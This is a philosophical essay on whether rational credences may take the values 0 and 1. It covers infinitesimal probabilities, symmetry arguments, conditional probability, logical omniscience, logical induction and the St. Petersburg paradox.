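The countability proof does not apply to hyperreal credences because an infinitesimal is below 1/(n + 1) for every n. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, cites a 1969 result by Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg. They showed that every point between 0 and 1 can have the same positive infinitesimal probability, while the probability of any interval differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal.

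*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* explains that a sum of countably many infinitesimals is not in general well defined, so defenders of infinitesimals give up countable additivity and keep only finite additivity. They also lose the standard proofs that opinions converge, because those proofs assume countable additivity.

### Williamson's coin

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that some possible events have probability 0 even if infinitesimals are allowed. In his example, a fair coin is tossed every second, forever, and the tosses are independent. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss after the first lands heads.

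1. Every toss lands heads exactly when the first toss does and all the later ones do. The first has a probability of 1/2 and is independent of the rest, so p = q/2.
2. The two events are of the same kind. Each is an endless run of heads by the same coin at one-second intervals, and they differ only in that one run starts a second later. So p = q.
3. It follows that p = p/2, and the only number equal to half of itself is 0.

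Hyperreal numbers obey the same rules of algebra as real numbers, so p cannot be an infinitesimal either.

Williamson supports the second step with another coin, exactly like the first, whose tosses begin when the first coin is tossed for the second time. The probability that a coin always lands heads shouldn't depend on when the tossing starts, so the new coin has probability p of always landing heads. From then on, the two coins are tossed together in the same way. The first coin's remaining tosses should therefore be just as likely to all land heads as the new coin's, which makes q equal to p.

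Defenders of regularity accept the first step but reject the second. Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that pairing each toss with the next preserves the features of the individual tosses but ignores the fact that the later run is a proper part of the longer one.

Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, finds a different asymmetry. In the usual mathematical model, the possible outcomes are complete sequences of heads and tails. "All heads" is true in one sequence, while "all heads from the second toss" is true in two, because the first toss could have been a tail. A set with one member can't have the same structure as a set with two, and if each sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, the probability of the second event, q, is twice that of the first, p. Howson adds that Bernstein and Wattenberg's result already shows this assignment is consistent, since infinite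 sequences of heads and tails can represent the points between 0 and 1 in binary.

Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers argued in 2018 that Williamson confuses two models, one in which the count of tosses starts at the first toss and one in which it starts at the second. "All heads from the first toss" has the same probability in the first model as "all heads from the second toss" has in the other. In their view, the similarity of the two runs supports only this equality between models, not the equality of the two probabilities within a single model.

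Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, defends Williamson against both replies. Parker argues that Howson compares the sets that represent the events in a model, whereas Williamson was comparing physical events. One can describe any event as a disjunction by mentioning something irrelevant. Winning the lottery is the same as either winning it and having tuna for lunch or winning it and not having tuna, but lunch makes no difference to the chance of winning. Likewise, the first toss is irrelevant to whether all the later ones land heads. Parker answers the charge of confusing two models by arguing that any accurate model must give p and q the same value. If the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and chances depend only on those laws and local circumstances, then two events that differ only in when they happen must have the same chance. An agent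 who knows this should have equal credences in them.

Howson and his allies are right that no contradiction follows from regularity alone. An agent can consistently hold that q = 2p. But as Parker shows, such an agent must let the chance of an endless run of heads depend on when the run starts or on tosses outside it.

### Symmetry on a circle and a sphere

A similar argument to Williamson's uses a single throw of a dart instead of an endless experiment. Suppose the throw picks out a point on a circle, with no preference for any direction. We mark a starting point on the circle, then the point one radian further round, the point two radians round, and so on without end. A full turn is 2π radians, which is irrational, so no two marks coincide. Rotating the whole set by one radian moves each mark to where the next one was, so the rotated set is the original set without its starting point. If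 rotation makes no difference to probability, the two sets are equally probable. By finite additivity, the probability of the starting point is the difference between their probabilities, which is 0.

Parker concedes that real throws are presumably not perfectly symmetrical and says only that a perfectly symmetrical throw seems possible. Such a throw would be impossible if every possible event had to have a positive probability.

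Weintraub's reply could be adapted to this case, since the rotated set is part of the original one, but it fails once the set is cut up. If the circle is divided into seven equal arcs, each is about 0.9 radians long, so rotating the marks in any one arc by a full radian moves them entirely outside that arc. If the marks in every arc had the same probability as their rotated copies, then summing over the seven arcs would make the original set and the rotated set equally probable, which regularity rules out. So in at least one arc, the marks differ in probability from an exact copy of themselves that does not overlap with them. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* stresses such disjoint cases for this reason.

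Howson answers that these violations of symmetry are only infinitesimal, which is well within any reasonable margin of error. That is true, but it undercuts the reason for introducing infinitesimals. If an infinitesimal error does not matter, then it does not matter whether a possible event gets probability 0 or the infinitesimal probability that a regular theory would give it.

A better defence of regularity comes from Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, who argue that symmetry cannot hold without exception anyway. Suppose a device at the centre of a hollow sphere fires a particle in a random direction. The mathematician Raphael Robinson proved in 1947 that one can divide the surface of the sphere into four sets A, B, C and D such that B is a rotation of B, C and D combined, and C is a rotation of A, B and C combined. If rotation makes no difference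 to probability, then

P(B) = P(B) + P(C) + P(D), so C and D have probability 0, and

P(C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C), so A and B have probability 0.

But the particle must hit one of the four sets, so their probabilities must add up to 1. Full symmetry therefore contradicts additivity, whether or not credences are regular. Goodsell and Nebel conclude that we must reject symmetry, and that an argument against regularity should not rely on it.

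Robinson's sets are so irregular that they have no area, unlike the simple sets in the arguments about the coin and the circle. Goodsell and Nebel acknowledge that one could limit symmetry and additivity to sets that have an area or a length and then run Williamson's argument as before. They think defenders of regularity have much less reason to accept the limited principles. This seems too quick, because the ordinary measures of length and area satisfy those principles, which were not invented to attack regularity. The symmetry arguments therefore still give some reason to reject regularity, though they don't show that it is incoherent.

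The conflict also arises without numerical probabilities. Pruss (2020) considers agents who only judge which of two events is more likely. Suppose that such an agent can compare any two events on the circle, and that reflecting both events in the same line never changes the comparison. If the agent judged an event less likely than its mirror image, it would also have to judge the mirror image less likely than the event, because reflecting both swaps them. So the agent must judge them equally likely. Every rotation is a combination of two reflections, so the agent must also judge an event as likely as any rotation of it. That again makes the set of marks as likely as the same set without its starting point, whereas a regular agent should find the larger set more likely. The agent can avoid the conflict by leaving some pairs of events unranked.

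### Larger spaces and finer numbers

Hájek also objects that infinitesimals only postpone the problem, because whatever set of numbers an agent uses for its credences, some space of possibilities is too large for it. Suppose all the possibilities are arranged in a line. For each possibility x, there is the event that the actual possibility comes before x. For the dart, this is the event that it lands to the left of x. Moving x to the right adds possibilities to this event, so by regularity and additivity its probability must rise. Each x therefore needs a different number, and the agent needs at least as many numbers as there are possibilities. Cantor proved that for every set there is a larger one, so no fixed set of numbers is enough for every space. Howson mentions a cardinality argument that Alexander Pruss published in 2013.

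A defender of regularity can reply that the agent may choose a hyperreal system to suit the space, since for any given space some hyperreal systems are large enough. This answers the objection mathematically, but it means that there is no single scale of credence for all agents and subjects.

Even on a fixed space, nothing determines which infinitesimal to use. Suppose P is a regular hyperreal probability function, and write each value P(A) as the nearest real number r(A) plus an infinitesimal remainder e(A), which may be negative or zero. Define P′(A) = r(A) + 2e(A). P′ is also additive, gives every possible event a positive value and ranks every pair of events in the same order. But it makes the dart twice as likely to hit any given point as P does. No fact about an agent seems to make P correct and P′ incorrect.

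Pruss writes in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities* (2018) that Hájek and Easwaran based their charge of arbitrariness on the claim that nobody can specify a particular system of hyperreals. Howson points out that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined one in 2004. But P and P′ take their values from the same system, so specifying the system does not decide between them. Howson himself calls the infinitesimal in Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction "rather arbitrary".

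Easwaran sees this surplus of distinctions as the main problem with hyperreal credences. They have a far more complex structure than anyone's confidence in an ordinary proposition, so they represent differences that do not exist. Easwaran also argues that they don't deliver one of the benefits their defenders wanted. The betting argument for regularity assumes that every ticket has an exactly fair price. But money comes in real amounts, so if an agent's credence in a claim is infinitesimal, no price for the ticket is exactly fair, because any positive price is too high and a price of zero is too low.

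Pruss has also objected that agents with infinitesimal credences can sometimes be almost certain in advance that new evidence will move a credence in a particular direction. For example, two lotteries might each have tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, where each ticket has the same infinitesimal chance of winning. Before the draws, the agent's credence that the second winning number will be higher than the first is about 1/2, by symmetry. If the agent then learns that the first winning number is 5,000, it becomes almost certain that the second will be higher, because only 5,000 tickets in the second lottery have numbers that low and their total probability is infinitesimal. Any other first number would have had the same effect, so the agent could predict the change before the first number was announced.

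An agent like this will sell a bet that pays $1 if the second number is higher for 51 cents before the first draw and buy it back for 99 cents afterwards, losing 48 cents whatever the first number is. The agent loses money because its credences are not countably additive, not because some of them are infinitesimal. An agent who gives each ticket a credence of 0 but the whole set a credence of 1 would make the same trades. A countably additive agent avoids this loss because it cannot regard a countably infinite lottery as fair. If every ticket had probability 0, the total would be 0, and if every ticket had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite.

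### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

Lewis wanted regularity mainly because he thought an agent should be able to learn any possible proposition. If conditional probability is a ratio, this requires a positive credence in everything the agent might learn. This requirement disappears if conditional probability is basic, as Hájek holds.

Karl Popper published axioms for this approach in 1955. A Popper function assigns a number P(A | B) to each pair of propositions A and B, without defining it in terms of unconditional credences. When P(B) is above 0, this number must equal the usual ratio, P(A and B) / P(B). When P(B) is 0, the rule P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B) becomes 0 = 0 whatever P(A | B) is, so the function has to supply the value.

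Suppose an agent gives every point on the line a credence of 0 and then learns that the dart landed on either 0.3 or 0.7. The ratio formula gives 0/0. A Popper function can assign 1/2 to each point, conditional on this evidence, so the agent's credence in 0.3 rises from 0 to 1/2. The axioms also permit 1/3 and 2/3, so the even split comes from the agent's view that the throw favours neither point.

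Popper functions thus let an agent respond to evidence that had a credence of 0, but they don't change how the agent responds to other evidence. If the agent learns that the dart landed in the left half of the line, its credence that the dart hit the point 0.3 stays at exactly 0, just as the astronauts' reports don't change a prior of 0 that the moon is made of green cheese.

Easwaran thinks that this limit is harmless. If an agent can learn propositions to which it gives a credence of 0, then learning some of them can lead it to believe others. If it can't learn them, as may be true of infinitely precise claims, then it isn't stubborn to keep giving them a credence of 0. This is a good answer for points on a line, but it doesn't justify giving a credence of 0 to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, since ordinary evidence could bear on that claim and the agent could have started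 with a credence of one in a million.

Infinitesimal credences do not solve this problem. If A has an infinitesimal credence and B an ordinary positive one, then P(A and B) is at most infinitesimal, and so is the result of dividing it by P(B). Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to ω that the moon is cheese. After n reports from astronauts, each 100 times more likely if the moon is cheese, the odds are 100^n to ω, which is still infinitesimal for every finite n. The agent satisfies regularity, but such reports can no more persuade them than they could an agent with a prior of 0. The argument from learning therefore supports a positive *real* credence in any hypothesis that ordinary evidence could confirm.

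Intuitively, a possible event must be more likely than a contradiction, but this seems impossible if both have a credence of 0. Easwaran answers that unconditional credence is only part of an agent's state of belief. One can call A more likely than B if P(A | A or B) is greater than P(B | A or B). If A is "the dart lands on 0.3" and B is a contradiction, these values are 1 and 0. Alternatively, one can call A more likely than B if A has a higher probability or B is a proper subset of A. A contradiction is the empty set, which is a proper subset of every possible event.

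Both methods have gaps. Inclusion does not rank "0.3 or 0.4" above "0.5", because neither set contains the other. Conditional probability ranks them 2/3 to 1/3 if the three points are equally likely given that one of them occurs. But it gives a tie between landing in the left half of the line including its endpoint and landing there excluding it, since both have probability 1 given the first. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, accepts that these proposals order possible and impossible events correctly, but presents a counterexample to all of them.

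Vann McGee showed that rounding hyperreal conditional probabilities to the nearest real number gives a Popper function, and that every Popper function arises this way. Many different hyperreal assignments yield the same Popper function, and Easwaran sees this as a reason to prefer Popper functions as the simpler representation.

### What expected utility ignores

Giving a possible event probability 0 also affects choice. Hájek imagines two prospects that depend on an endless series of fair coin tosses. If every toss lands heads, the agent goes to heaven on the first prospect and to hell on the second. Otherwise nothing happens. If heaven and hell have finite utilities, both prospects have an expected utility of 0, because each utility is multiplied by 0. An agent that considers only expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer the first.

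Yet the first prospect is better in one possible state and equal in all the others, so statewise dominance requires an agent to prefer it. Hájek and Easwaran both suggest that expected utility theory can be supplemented here. The theory need not require indifference between prospects with the same expected utility, so dominance can break the tie.

Kosonen proves that this tie-breaker is incompatible with the continuity axiom. Take three prospects, and suppose that utility equals the amount of money:

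- A pays $10 if the coin lands heads on every toss, and nothing otherwise.
- B pays $1 if the coin lands heads on every toss, and nothing otherwise.
- C is a certain loss of $10.

By dominance, A is better than B and B is better than C. Continuity then requires some mixture of A and C to be better than B. This mixture gives A with probability p, where p is below 1, and C with probability 1 − p.

| Prospect | Probability 0 | Probability p | Probability 1 − p |
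|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of A and C | $10 | $0 | −$10 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $0 |

The $10 prize adds nothing to the expected utility of the mixture, which is −10 × (1 − p). This is negative for every p below 1, while B has an expected utility of 0. Even at p = 0.999, the mixture has an expected loss of one cent. Dominance only breaks ties in expected utility, and there is no tie here, so B is better than every mixture of A and C. Continuity therefore fails, although each ranking seems reasonable by itself.

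Infinitesimal probabilities help only if the agent also changes the continuity axiom. Kosonen notes that if they only break ties, B still beats every mixture. If they enter the calculation in full, and the coin has an infinitesimal chance ε of always landing heads, then B is worth ε and the mixture is worth 10pε − 10(1 − p). For the mixture to be better, 1 − p must be less than about 0.9ε, so p must be infinitesimally close to 1, and no ordinary probability below 1 is that close. The agent would have to weaken continuity to allow infinitesimal probabilities in the mixtures as well.

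An agent who wants to keep the standard axioms can restrict dominance to states with a positive real probability. Kosonen points out that theorists usually define dominance this way, and that expected utility theory then satisfies it. But the restricted principle gives the agent no reason to prefer a prospect that might lead to heaven over one that might lead to hell if the two differ only in a state of probability 0. An agent who wants to keep that preference can give up continuity, which is also a premise of standard arguments for bounded utility.

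## Certainty about mathematics and logic

Cromwell's rule lets an agent be certain of logical truths, which no evidence could show to be false, but it can be hard to know which sentences are logical truths. The second probability axiom applies to every logical truth, whether or not anyone has proved it, and on stronger readings it applies to all of mathematics as well. An agent who satisfies the axiom is logically omniscient, which means certain of every theorem from the outset, however long its shortest proof.

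### Logical omniscience

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), finds this demand absurd. He writes that not knowing the least prime number above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

The first two odd candidates are 1,000,001, which is 101 × 9,901, and 1,000,003. Suppose an agent has not yet checked whether 1,000,003 is prime. Roughly one in 13.8 numbers of about this size is prime (13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million), so 7% is a sensible starting credence. The number is odd, which doubles the credence to 14%, because all large primes are odd but only half of all numbers are. Its digits add up to 4, so it isn't divisible by 3, and the credence rises to 22%. It doesn't end in 5, which raises the credence to 27%, and it isn't divisible by 7, which raises it to 32%.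 To settle the matter, the agent would have to divide by all 168 primes below 1,000.

These credences are reasonable, but they all violate the axioms. 1,000,003 is prime, so on the stronger readings the agent should have had a credence of 1 before doing any division. The rule of thumb behind the figures is also imperfect. It multiplies the credence by q/(q − 1) for each prime q that does not divide the number, which gives about 0.89 after all 168 divisions, even though a number of this size that passes every test is certainly prime.

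A credence of 32% also exposes the agent to a Dutch book. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't to exploit them in this way.

The weaker readings of the axiom are only somewhat less demanding. An agent who applies it only to logic may doubt the axioms of arithmetic, but must still be certain that 1,000,003 is prime if they hold. Even sentences that combine claims using only "and", "or" and "not" can be hard to classify. A truth table for a sentence with 300 component claims has 2^300 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

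Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no program can compute a function that obeys the addition rule and gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This holds however fast the computer is. Such a program would give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, so anyone could separate the two groups by approximating each value and checking whether it is closer to 0 or 1. But no algorithm can separate them, by a known theorem of logic.

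### Yudkowsky's case against certainty

In the 2008 essay *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky begins his case against certainty in arithmetic with calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A person with a credence of 1 − 1/n in each of n similar statements should expect about one of them to be false. Someone who is 99.99% sure that 2 + 2 = 4 should therefore be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once.

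Yudkowsky allows that people may be this reliable about "2 + 2 = 4", but doubts it for "53 is a prime number". Dividing 53 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough to check that it is prime, but 51 (3 × 17) and 91 (7 × 13) look just as prime at a glance. A credence of 99.9999% implies one error in a million statements. Making that many would take most of a year, at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. A credence of 1 implies no errors in any number of statements.

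The argument shows that a good record alone can't justify certainty. If someone has made n such judgements without a mistake, the usual rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that their error rate is below 3/n, which is never 0. It is less clear which statements count as similar to "2 + 2 = 4", since there may not be a million independent ones that are as simple. Calibration also doesn't rule out a credence of 1 in principle, because someone who was certain only of truths would be perfectly calibrated. The argument applies to people who sometimes mistake a falsehood for an obvious truth, including anyone who does arithmetic.

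An earlier essay, *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* (2007), describes evidence that would persuade Yudkowsky that two and two make three. He imagines putting two earplugs beside two others one morning and finding three, though none has vanished. When he works out the sum on paper, he also gets three, which matches what he remembers. Yudkowsky argues that people came to believe 2 + 2 = 4 through observation and the workings of their brains, so different observations could have led them to believe something else.

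An agent certain of arithmetic could attribute everything in the story to a fault in its own brain, much as an agent certain that the moon is rock would blame a hoax for any evidence to the contrary. The story shows what would change a person's mind, but not whether it should. But someone who suspects a fault in their brain has no obvious reason to trust the part that does arithmetic.

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky adds an argument from the log-odds scale, where distance measures evidence and 0 and 1 are infinitely far away. Moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.02 decibels of evidence, while moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10, even though the second change in probability is smaller. Infinity is not a real number because it breaks the rules of arithmetic that real numbers obey. Yudkowsky similarly proposes to exclude 0 and 1 from the probabilities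 because many theorems need special clauses to handle them.

### Three objections

Standard probability theory requires probabilities of 0 and 1. Its axioms assign 1 to tautologies and 0 to contradictions, and one of the most common calculations, adding up all the ways something can happen, relies on a total of 1. Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would have to prove such results again by other means, and answers that real lists of possibilities are never complete. A die might land on its edge, or a meteor might hit it. But a critic can add "or something else happens" to the list, which brings the total back to 1. Yudkowsky considers using a symbol for all the possibilities nobody has thought of. He would prefer a theory without the symbol, but does not supply such a theory.

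A better reply treats the probability of 1 as a rule of calculation. An agent can set P(A or not-A) to 1 in a calculation without believing that it cannot misclassify a sentence, just as an engineer can use equations for a frictionless surface without believing that any surface is frictionless. This reply keeps Yudkowsky's advice about belief but gives up the claim that 0 and 1 are not probabilities.

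The argument from log odds has a separate weakness, because a change of scale cannot settle which values are permissible. Physicists sometimes measure speed by "rapidity", a scale on which successive boosts in one direction add up and the speed of light is at infinity. The formula has the same form as the one for log odds, yet light does travel at the speed that this scale puts at infinity. On this scale, it is clear that no finite series of boosts will bring a slower object up to the speed of light, and Yudkowsky can correctly say that no finite amount of evidence will bring a doubtful agent to certainty. But Lindley's exemption concerns an agent who is certain of logical truths from the start and needs no evidence for them.

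Critics can also distinguish doubt about one's own reasoning from doubt about the claim. A person who has just checked 53 might put the chance of a slip at 1 in 10,000, and this seems to be a fact about the person and not about 53. The natural reply is that if the check is the person's only ground for the claim, doubt about one must affect the other. Suppose the claim is certain if there was no slip and has an even chance of being true if there was one. The credence should then be

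(0.9999 × 1) + (0.0001 × 0.5) = 0.99995.

The 0.5 in this sum already breaks the axioms, though. Since 53 is prime whether or not anyone slips, a coherent agent must use 1 in both places, which makes the total 1. So the reply will not persuade someone who holds that rational credences must be fully coherent. But it seems perfectly reasonable for a mathematician to become less confident in a long proof on learning that its author is careless, and that is a good reason to look for a weaker standard.

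### Hacking and Garber

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that an agent need be certain of a logical truth only once the agent knows it to be a logical truth. On this view, anything the agent does not yet know to be impossible counts as possible. Before doing the 168 divisions, the agent cannot rule out that 1,000,003 is composite, so it may have a credence of 32% that the number is prime. Afterwards, its credence must be 1. The bookmaker who profits from the earlier credence is exploiting ignorance, as someone with inside information about a horse race might.

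Hacking's standard is realistic but permissive. It allows an agent who hasn't noticed that 2,000,006 is twice 1,000,003 to give "1,000,003 is prime" a credence of 32% and "2,000,006 is twice a prime" a credence of 80%. Garber objects that if coherence depends on what an agent knows about logic, little of the mathematical structure of probability remains, and the theory has to rely on the disputed notion of knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues add that relaxing the axioms until an agent finds a proof doesn't settle what credence the agent should have before then.

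Garber's proposal responds to a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. In 1915, Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. If evidence e already has a credence of 1, then P(h | e) = P(h), so e can't raise the credence in a new theory h. Yet Einstein's confidence rose. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that h entails e, which a logically omniscient agent would have known from the start. Assuming logical omniscience therefore also distorts the account of how scientists learn about the physical world.

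To allow for such discoveries, Garber gives up a single language for the whole of science and considers only the sentences that matter to a particular problem, which might be h, e and "h entails e". The theory treats each as an atom with no internal structure, so a "possible state of the world" is any way of making the atoms true or false. Coherence then requires certainty only about tautologies built from these atoms, such as "h or not-h". An agent can have a credence of 0.4 in "h entails e" without exposing itself to a sure loss, because there is a state in which that atom is false.

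The word "entails" should still mean something, so Garber adds a condition. Writing A ⊢ B for "A entails B", it is

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

An agent who is certain of both A and A ⊢ B must be certain of B. Garber proves that some credence function satisfies this condition while giving every atom of the form A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

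An agent can now learn a logical fact by ordinary conditionalization. Suppose, for illustration, that Einstein's prior in h was 0.3, and he thought h had an 80% chance of entailing the facts about Mercury if h was true and a 20% chance if it was false. Discovering the entailment would raise his credence in h to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. Garber's condition doesn't require the credence to rise, because reversing the 80% and the 20% would also satisfy it, and the discovery would then lower his credence. Garber shows that uncertainty about logic is compatible with a form of coherence, but says little about how uncertain an agent should be.

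### Logical induction

Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to supply the missing guidance. They treat credences in mathematical sentences as prices on a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 32 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.32. The agent announces prices each day, while a slow "deductive process" outputs theorems. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.

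The agent must buy and sell at its own prices. It trades with computer programs, called traders, that read the history of prices and place orders each day. A trader's running time on day n may grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit. A *logical inductor* is an agent whose prices no such trader can exploit.

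Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys a share every day risks a limited sum until the deductive process outputs the theorem, and afterwards makes 50 cents a day forever. Because the trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk, the agent isn't a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their construction needs each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys a sentence at a low price and sells it at a high one must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which it cannot profit.

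The price of every theorem approaches 1. If it settled at 0.95 instead, a trader could wait for the proof and then make about 5 cents a day without limit. An agent could achieve this much by pricing everything at 0 and changing a price to 1 whenever a proof appeared, but a logical inductor does more. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For any single input, running the program proves it, but that may take centuries. The sentence about the nth input is quick to write down, and its price on day n approaches 1 as n grows, long before the program finishes. Otherwise, a trader who noticed the pattern could keep buying such sentences for less than they are worth. Where there is no pattern to exploit, prices follow frequencies. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1.

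Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof in the chosen theory. By the non-dogmatism theorem, the price of such a sentence converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If the price went to 0, a trader with a dollar could exploit the market by spending 50 cents on the sentence when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share, so the trader would collect unlimited shares for at most $1, and they might all pay out, because no proof ever rules this out.

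A related theorem puts a lower bound on the limiting price, which Cromwell's rule does not. If the shortest program that prints an undecided sentence is k bits long, the sentence's limiting price is above C × 2^−k, where C is a positive constant for that inductor.

These guarantees concern the limit, and a logical inductor may break Cromwell's rule on any single day. It could set all its prices to 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from one day's prices. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct even assigns 0 to all but finitely many sentences *every* day, because it has not yet processed the rest. These zeros do not prevent later learning, because a logical inductor recalculates its prices each day instead of conditionalizing, and can raise a 0 to any value. The argument from learning against extreme credences therefore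 applies only to agents that learn by conditionalizing.

### Coherence in the limit

A logical inductor's prices are fully coherent in the limit but may violate the probability axioms at any finite time. On day 17, for example, an inductor might price a conjunction at 12 cents and one of its two parts at 1 cent. De Finetti's test required that nobody be able to guarantee even a small profit. The test for logical inductors requires only that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains, so an agent may lose a large sum to Dutch books and still pass.

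Garber had already objected that if coherence were a goal for the end of inquiry, we could infer nothing from the theorems of probability about a rational person's beliefs at any given time. Logical induction partly answers this objection. If a quickly generated series of sentences always satisfies some linear relation, the inductor's daily prices come to satisfy it approximately. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs on the nth input come to add up to about 1 by day n, even if nobody will know the output for centuries.

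These theorems put no useful bound on how long this takes. Mercier and colleagues raise a similar objection to probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit, which include a logical inductor's final prices. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they often know how fast their estimates converge. Without such knowledge, a finite reasoner cannot tell whether today's value is close to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues argue that a small error is therefore no better for such a reasoner than a large one.

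Open-mindedness can also conflict with a condition named after the logician Haim Gaifman, which sets the probability of a generalization about all numbers equal to the limit of the probability that it holds for the first n. Mercier and colleagues prove that an agent who meets this condition and is certain of every theorem can't be uncertain about arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. If it is true, a finite calculation proves each case, so the first n cases have probability 1 for every n, and the conjecture must have probability 1. If it is false, a finite calculation proves that some case is a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0. The same reasoning extends step by step to every sentence of arithmetic. The agent therefore gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, and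 Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences.

Logical inductors violate Gaifman's condition. If a generalization is true but unprovable, the price of each instance goes to 1 while the price of the generalization stays below 1 forever. An extended Cromwell's rule would also keep the probability of a claim without a proof below 1. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013, in a result Garrabrant and colleagues cite, that no computable method can combine non-dogmatism with Gaifman's condition and even a weak form of coherence in the limit.

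Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and has no way to select which questions to work on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that the way it revises particular beliefs is not very transparent.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about two programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will do so has just two states, proof found and proof not found. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the other program cooperates" and adjust it as the search continued.

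*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which builds on work by Paul Christiano and others, seeks a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from heuristic arguments about it. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns by giving more weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far. The starting figure of 7% for 1,000,003 is a heuristic estimate, since it rests on the density of primes and needs no record of past forecasts. A full theory would also need a way to combine heuristic arguments, so that 168 divisions that found no factor led to a credence of 1 and not 0.89.

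## How unbounded utility makes expected values diverge

An agent who follows Cromwell's rule gives small credences to many unlikely claims. Whether these credences should affect its choices depends on how much is at stake. If utility is unbounded, payoffs can grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, and expected utility may then be infinite or undefined.

### The St. Petersburg game

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game of this kind in a letter of 1713, using a die. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer simplified it by replacing the die with a coin. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^n if that takes n tosses. The probability of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2^n, so each possible result adds $1 to the expected payoff:

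(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum grows past every finite amount, so someone who maximizes expected money should pay any price for a ticket. But the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less, and only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than $1,000. Bernoulli wrote that no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play.

The expected payoff is infinite only because of very long runs of tails. If the bank can pay at most $2^40 (about $1.1 trillion), and pays that amount whenever the game would owe more, the expected payoff is only $41. Each of the first 40 possible outcomes contributes $1, and all the longer runs together contribute another $1.

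The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that reaches the same conclusion without summing an infinite series. Suppose the bank calls the game off if there are no heads in the first ten tosses. That game is worth $10. The full game never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth at least $10. The same reasoning works for a thousand tosses or a million, so the full game is worth more than any finite sum. Yet the player is practically certain to win a finite sum. If the bank seals the winnings in an envelope, the player should turn down every finite offer for the unopened envelope, while knowing that some of those offers exceed what is inside.

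### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's larger prizes

Cramer answered that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. In an early case of bounded utility, he wrote that a prize beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure than that sum. If all prizes above $2^24 (about $17 million) are worth only as much as $2^24, the ticket is worth $25.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published a different answer in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation, assumes that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. An extra ducat is then worth twice as much to someone with 50,000 ducats as to someone with 100,000. This means du = b dx/x for some constant b, so utility is proportional to the logarithm of wealth.

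For a player who owns nothing except the prize, and with b set to 1, the expected utility of the game is

Σ (1/2^n) × log(2^n) = log 2 × Σ n/2^n = 2 log 2 = log 4.

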